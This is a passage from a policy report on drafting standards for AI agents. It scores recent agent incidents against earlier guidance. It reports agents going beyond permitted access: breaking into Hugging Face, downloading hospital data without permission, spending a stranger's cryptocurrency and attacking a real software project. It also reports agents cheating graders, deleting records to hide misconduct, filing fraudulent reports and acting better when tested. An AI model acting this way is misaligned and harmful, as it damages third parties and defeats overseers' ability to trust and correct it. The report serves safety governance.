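Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating. Many carried on because they predicted that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. This is a clear example of the behaviour in NIST's third group of risks, satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

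OpenAI blames a combination of causes. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted goals from one another. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not damage an outside system. Another agent then told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline. The October definition does not settle whether a message from a fellow agent counts as an instruction. The natural reading is that such a message doesn't count, because the second agent was neither the operator nor an outside attacker, and the definition allows for several agents acting together.

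An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant these were, much as the warning after Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full activity came on 19 July, 54 days after the first recorded internet access.

According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), the company's technical report also said that some models had tried to hide misconduct by deleting or altering records. Investigators depend on those records, so the published account is less certain.

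In a less destructive case in June 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to store information and coordinate their work, and one tried to preserve material while an administrator was deleting it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated this as "misalignment", meaning a model acted against its developer's intentions, and distinguished it from the attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The October definition of a control incident partly fills that gap because it doesn't require a security breach.

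OpenAI then began publishing individual cases. On 16 September it released six and announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six cases were the first reported under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later.

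*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. On 26 June another agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to complete a task, and OpenAI discovered the spending in September. In both cases the model questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical, then went ahead. On 6 October a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

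The hospital-bed case also shows how training can make such behaviour more likely. The automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct despite the unauthorised download. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program fails to detect successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and so encourages more of it.

### Australia's Medicare portal and a British test

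In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI did not name the government site in its hospital-bed report, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same event.

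In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it less likely to attack, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not fully carry over to real use.

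### Scoring the incidents

The table compares each case only with texts published before it happened. It includes demonstrated flaws but leaves out cases in which criminals used agents as tools, because those agents did what their users wanted.

| Date | Event | Closest earlier text | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Researchers show that planted text can make Copilot leak data | OWASP's 2024 list | Foreseen but safeguard inadequate |
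| July 2025 | Replit's agent deletes a live database | OWASP's 2024 list | Foreseen but safeguard unused |
| July 2025 | Gemini's coding tool loses a user's files | OWASP's 2024 list | Foreseen but safeguard inadequate |
| September 2025 | Researchers find a similar leak in Agentforce | OWASP's 2024 list | Foreseen but safeguard inadequate |
| September 2025 | Email package copies agents' messages | OWASP's 2024 list | Foreseen but safeguard inadequate |
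| February 2026 | Intruder publishes a false version of Cline | OWASP's list for agents | Foreseen but safeguard unused |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's agents coordinate on a German wiki | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope |
| June 2026 | Agent downloads hospital-bed data | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope |
| June 2026 | Agent breaches the Medicare portal | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope, if it happened in training or testing |
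| June 2026 | Agent spends a stranger's cryptocurrency | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope |
| July 2026 | Agents break into Hugging Face | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope |
| July 2026 | Claude attacks a real software project in a test | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope |
| October 2026 | Grading model tries to submit false reports | NIST's request for information | Left out of scope |

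The two "safeguard unused" verdicts are fairly well supported. OWASP had recommended giving a model only the access it needs and requiring human approval for damaging actions. Replit's agent could delete live data without approval, and the bug-sorting agent had more access than its job required. The same advice would have helped the user of Gemini's tool less, because the task required moving files. Checking suppliers would not have reliably revealed the problem with the email package, since its earlier versions had worked as described.

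The seven "left out of scope" verdicts are more debatable. NIST had named the hazard in January and listed limited access and human oversight among the possible safeguards. OpenAI was already using isolation, and it failed. Someone who considers only the hazard, not the setting, could therefore classify all seven as "foreseen but safeguard inadequate". But NIST only asked questions in its request for information, the OWASP and Singapore texts covered agents in use, and the AI Act exempted most testing. No published agent standard set out how to contain a capable model during training.

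Either way, none of the 13 cases counts as "not foreseen". This result warrants some caution because phrases such as "rogue agents" and "misaligned objectives" are broad enough to match almost any misbehaviour, as are the long prompt lists in UL 4600. A stricter test would be whether anyone had warned that agents with separate tasks might build a shared message board. OWASP's December 2025 list included collusion between agents, which is close to that warning, but a developer could not have learned from it which systems to watch.

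No case counts as "foreseen and prevented" either, but prevented failures rarely leave a record. The table also depends heavily on OpenAI, which supplied six of the seven latest rows. OpenAI may have had more incidents than its competitors, or it may have looked harder for them and published more.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research organisation METR, which tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of these (57%), the agent knowingly went beyond its task and was also deceptive in some way. METR collects only cases of deliberate misbehaviour, so this percentage does not apply to agent failures in general.

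### How the October practices answer the July incident

Work on incidents without an attacker had started before the Hugging Face break-in. A NIST workshop on 14 May brought together more than 400 people to discuss attacks as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, summarises the results and plans an update to NIST's general advice on cybersecurity incidents. The October practices, however, match the events of the summer closely:

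| Stage | Practices | Similar event at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | Set technical controls and train staff to respond | Agents with separate tasks communicated and reached the internet |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity and protect the monitoring systems | Early signs in late May did not reach the people who needed them |
| Respond | Preserve evidence and stop the activity | Some models deleted or altered records |
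| Recover | Verify containment before restarting agents | Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | Most cases from May and June became public months later |

Under the detailed advice, developers should limit agents to approved ways of communicating, restrict network access to a short list of permitted destinations, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such work.

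The practices appeared about three months after the July break-in. General rules for the earlier technologies took a median of six years, but many of those were finished standards or binding rules, which take longer to agree on than voluntary advice. The close match isn't evidence of foresight, because the agencies already knew what had happened. Every incident in the table probably happened before the practices were published, so their fit with later failures is still untested.

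Companies have revised their guidance in the same direction. In 2026 the network equipment maker Cisco added "Agentic Autonomy Failures" to its list of threats, with three new techniques and eight subtypes. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* says such failures had recently occurred.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October text leaves victims dangerously exposed. The text does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, and it recommends that developers give outsiders a way to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a government in Australia's position still could not use them to make a developer report a breach promptly.

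### Harms with no record so far

Drafters of agent standards now have documented cases of deleted data, leaks, break-ins, an unauthorised payment and deception to work from. For those failures, their position is more like that of OAuth's drafters in 2013, who already had several years of use to learn from.

For some of the gravest hazards they still have to guess. As of December 2026 there is no well-documented public case of any of the following:

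- an AI agent of this kind killing or seriously injuring someone through an uninstructed action, although robotaxis, which fall under other standards, have injured people
- an agent causing a long outage of a power grid, water system or similar service without instructions
- an agent copying its own model to outside computers and continuing to run beyond its developer's control
- an attacker using a backdoor planted in a model to cause serious harm through an agent
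- an agent's help leading to an attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon
- a failure spreading through the agents of many different companies and causing widespread damage.

Several of these already appear in the standards. NIST's request for information mentions backdoors and threats to critical infrastructure, and the October practices mention unauthorised control of machinery and copies of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

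It is too early to call any of them false alarms. Capable agents have been in wide use for only a short time, and developers have restricted some of the access that would make the worst outcomes possible. Incidents can also take months to enter the public record. OpenAI, for example, did not discover three of its June incidents until August or September.

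## What the record implies for drafting agent standards

Drafters of agent standards will miss some failures whatever they do. The history of older technologies suggests six drafting choices that could make those misses less harmful or easier to notice. The evidence comes from a few related cases, so these choices are sensible but unproven.

### Putting gaps and assumptions in writing

Six of the 18 failures in the older technologies fell outside the relevant standard. A committee should therefore publish a list of the hazards its standard leaves out, explain why, and name any other document that covers them. If the agent standards of early 2026 had included such lists, readers could have seen that none of the standards explained how to contain a model during training.

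*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) is a good example of stating what a standard does not cover. It proposes a certificate that would put an upper limit on how often random disturbances make an AI system fail. The paper states that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, because the method follows aviation in treating failures as random. A buyer would then know to look elsewhere for evidence about security.

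CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, warned NIST that mandatory disclosures could create "a roadmap for attackers". The warning has some merit, since the intruder who broke into Shimomura's computers used a method that Morris had published. But CCIA was worried about disclosing weaknesses in specific models, and a list of excluded hazards reveals much less. Sensitive details can also stay private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing a summary of each safety audit and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

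Drafters should also list whom they are relying on to behave well. X.509 assumed that certificate issuers were honest, and OAuth assumed that clients would not connect to a dishonest server on purpose. For agents, the list would include the developer, the operator, tool suppliers, other agents and the model itself. During the Hugging Face break-in, one agent paused over the possible damage and another told it to proceed. Requiring agents to treat each other's messages as untrusted would have addressed that weakness.

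The most dangerous assumptions are the ones nobody notices, as Downer would point out, but a committee can go through the parties one by one and ask what would happen if each were careless or hostile. It doesn't have to imagine a particular attack to do this. Fett and colleagues found the OAuth mix-up attack after letting the attacker in their model run a provider.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a standard that requires an audit should state which level it means.

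### Power to refuse and a duty to report

Each safeguard needs someone who can refuse products that lack it, just as browser makers can reject certificates. CCIA wants the US government to favour secure systems when it buys, and Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits and AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Fire insurers took on a similar role in the 1880s by publishing rules for electric wiring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a standard is credible only if it reduces harm and its checks can catch "attempts to game the standard".

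However, a condition on buying a product does not cover experiments run before there is a product, and the Hugging Face break-in happened at that stage. The condition should therefore apply to the whole company. A government could refuse to buy from a developer that does not contain its models during training, and an insurer could refuse to cover it. This works less well when the buyer depends on one supplier, as browser makers found when they had to phase out Symantec slowly.

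Developers should also have to report incidents and near-misses. Under a voluntary system, the most open company looks the most dangerous, and OpenAI may already have this problem. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, adds that companies may avoid sharing safety information with competitors for fear of breaking antitrust law. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on such cooperation in December 2024. A 2014 statement still supports sharing information about cyber threats, but it mainly describes threats such as malicious web addresses, and the institute wants it to cover prompt injection as well. Requiring companies to report to a government body would avoid much of this antitrust problem, because they would not be reporting to one another.

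A legal duty would not make the records complete, since hospital staff miss most of the harm around them. Automatic recording would help. *Embodied AI* (2025) proposes "black boxes" for AI-driven robots, which would store sensor data and, if possible, the system's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. Software agents are easier to record than robots, but some of OpenAI's models deleted or altered records, so the logs must be kept where the agent cannot change them.

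### A revision date and a public score

Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. California's vetoed AI bill, S.B. 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of that much computation would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would drop below $100 million in about 16 months, and the bill would then stop covering new models trained with just over 10²⁶ operations. The state could have changed the operations threshold starting in 2027, but not the cost threshold.

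A standard should therefore have a fixed revision date, and certain events should bring the revision forward. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing an audit after new releases and serious incidents, and want its findings to lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. Companies can fairly reply that they cannot build to rules that keep changing. The schedule for shortening the lifetimes of web certificates offers a compromise. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum agreed on cuts that run until 2029, which gives site owners time to prepare. Emergency changes could be limited to safeguards that an incident has shown to be inadequate.

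Before each revision, someone outside the committee should score how well the hazard list matches the incidents since the last revision, and publish the score. Scoring would tempt drafters to word entries broadly, like the single entry that accounted for most of the matches in the German radiotherapy study. The scorer should therefore count a match only if the entry would have led a competent designer to add a safeguard, and should also publish the score without the most frequently matched entry.

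Early scores would be imprecise. If a list covered 8 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of incidents it covers would run from 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

### Whether to draft early

TechNet, another technology trade group, told NIST that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which techniques work best, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is an example. Parliament was worried about steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, so it limited road vehicles to 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The speed limits still applied to much lighter cars until Parliament raised them in 1896. But fatal accidents had already happened by 1865, so waiting for evidence would not have prevented this mistake, though a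 revision date might have ended it sooner.

Early standards can also give false assurance. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The researchers warn that approval based on benchmarks would "falsely certify unsafe systems". Vague rules can do the same. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 required "suitable" lifeboats without giving a number. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it was wrecked, and at least 70 people died. Lindsey infers that an inspector had approved the steamboat.

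The third worry is the cost to small firms. Lindsey quotes an open letter in which a venture capital firm warned that S.B. 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development". Lindsey also describes how large meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906 once taxpayers were to pay for it, and how the law created "administrative barriers to entry" for smaller competitors. Fixed costs are the basic problem. A $100,000 audit takes 10% of a company's revenue if it earns $1 million a year, but only 0.01% if it earns $1 billion.

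The main argument for drafting early is that installed systems are hard to change. The California report on AI policy called the internet's early years a "missed opportunity", and some small devices still had predictable TCP sequence numbers 35 years after Morris's warning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that "early AI governance creates network effects", because safety standards attract talent and investment, and registries of computing power make monitoring possible. NIST says in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* that it hopes industry-led standards will help agents become "widely adopted with confidence". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports "urgent demand from industry" for faster work on standards.

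The arguments for and against writing standards early apply to different parts of an agent. Protocols for identity, access and logging become hard to replace once they are widely used, so they need early attention. Companies replace models every few months, so detailed rules for model behavior can wait or be set to expire quickly. Early protocols may still contain mistakes, as OAuth's implicit grant did, so they should include a way to retire old versions.

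CCIA and TechNet would both rather the government set outcomes and leave the methods to companies, and both cite aviation as a model. Aviation's record only partly supports them, since DO-178 is mostly prescriptive and the 787's batteries failed under a rule that set a goal. An outcome also has to be measurable. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI framework sets a numerical level of acceptable risk, whereas aviation's rules do.

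The Competitive Enterprise Institute suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision before wider release. Sandboxes could also test draft standards, since a safeguard that fails in a small trial does less damage than one that fails worldwide.

### How courts are likely to use early standards

Most agent standards are voluntary, so much of their legal force may come from lawsuits over harm. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 US cases that discussed industry standards. Following a standard almost never settled a case in a company's favour, and breaking one was rarely enough to make the company liable. Courts mostly treated standards as evidence of which dangers were foreseeable and which precautions were feasible.

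In 1932, a court found tugboat owners negligent after their boats, which had no radios, missed a storm warning. Going without radios was customary, but the court reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. More recently, a jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million, even though the judge had let the company cite an engineering standard to argue that drivers had to supervise its driver-assistance system.

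Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially unwilling to treat early AI standards as a legal duty or a defence. Standards usually gain authority after years of accidents and repairs, but AI standards are appearing before engineers have agreed on what works. Their sample of cases is not comprehensive, and ChatGPT helped find patterns in it and wrote a first draft of the analysis, which Hurwitz revised. The legal effect of compliance also varies by jurisdiction. Pennsylvania does not let manufacturers use compliance as a defence in certain design-defect cases, while some other states presume that a compliant product is not defective unless the injured person shows otherwise. In the EU, a company that follows the official AI standards is presumed to have met the AI Act, but this does not automatically protect it from injury claims.

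This weakens the incentive to comply, but it also makes that incentive depend more on whether the standard works. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a 50% chance of having to pay if it does. Its expected cost is $500,000. Suppose also that compliance, when used as evidence, reduces the chance of having to pay to 40%. Before the cost of complying, the company would save:

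| Legal effect of compliance | Standard halves accidents | Standard has no effect on accidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete shield | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Evidence only | $300,000 | $100,000 |

If compliance completely shields the company from liability, a good standard is worth no more to it than a useless one, but if compliance is only evidence, the good standard is worth three times as much.

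A published list of excluded hazards would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. This would encourage companies to deal with the gaps, but it would also give industry members of a committee a reason to resist publishing the list. Companies already have a similar reason to keep the promises in their own safety policies vague, because an injured person can use a breach of the policy as evidence of negligence.

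Clear answers may take years because parties often settle before an appeal court can rule, as reportedly happened in January 2026 in a prominent lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. Hurwitz and Lu also expect disputes about whether a given standard applies to the model's developer, the company that built a product on the model or the business that used the product.

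### How far the historical comparison reaches

Critics object to historical analogies for AI, particularly the one with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarises the objections. These are that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect than nuclear material, comes largely from private companies and is developing quickly in uncertain directions, and that experts disagree about its risks.

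Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close, because it can supply concepts, warn of approaches that failed and widen the range of policies considered. Learning why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of using history for warnings, but it gives much less support to using it for predictions, such as expecting agent standards to take six years because older ones did.

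Failures are harder to foresee with agents than with the older technologies. A car has a fairly fixed set of functions, while an agent chooses its own steps and can combine tools in ways its developer never considered. The software trade group BSA told NIST that switching between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Airliners became safer partly because lessons from one model still applied to the next, but a new AI model may behave so differently that much of the evidence from earlier models is unreliable. Like web certificates and internet protocols, agents also face attackers who adapt.

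Developers can test agents on a scale that was impossible for reactors. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in N attempts, testers need about 3N independent attempts without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 attempts, which a developer can run on many computers at once. Testing Rasmussen's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years this way would take 60,000 reactor-years, about 12 times what US reactors have accumulated. Investigators can also replay an agent's incident with one detail changed, which is impossible with a fatal crash. The UK AI Security Institute has done this.

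These results apply only if the tests resemble real use. An attacker will look for conditions the tests left out, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Testing can also cause harm, since the Hugging Face break-in and the attack on a real software project both happened during tests. Developers therefore need reliable containment before they test capable agents on a large scale.
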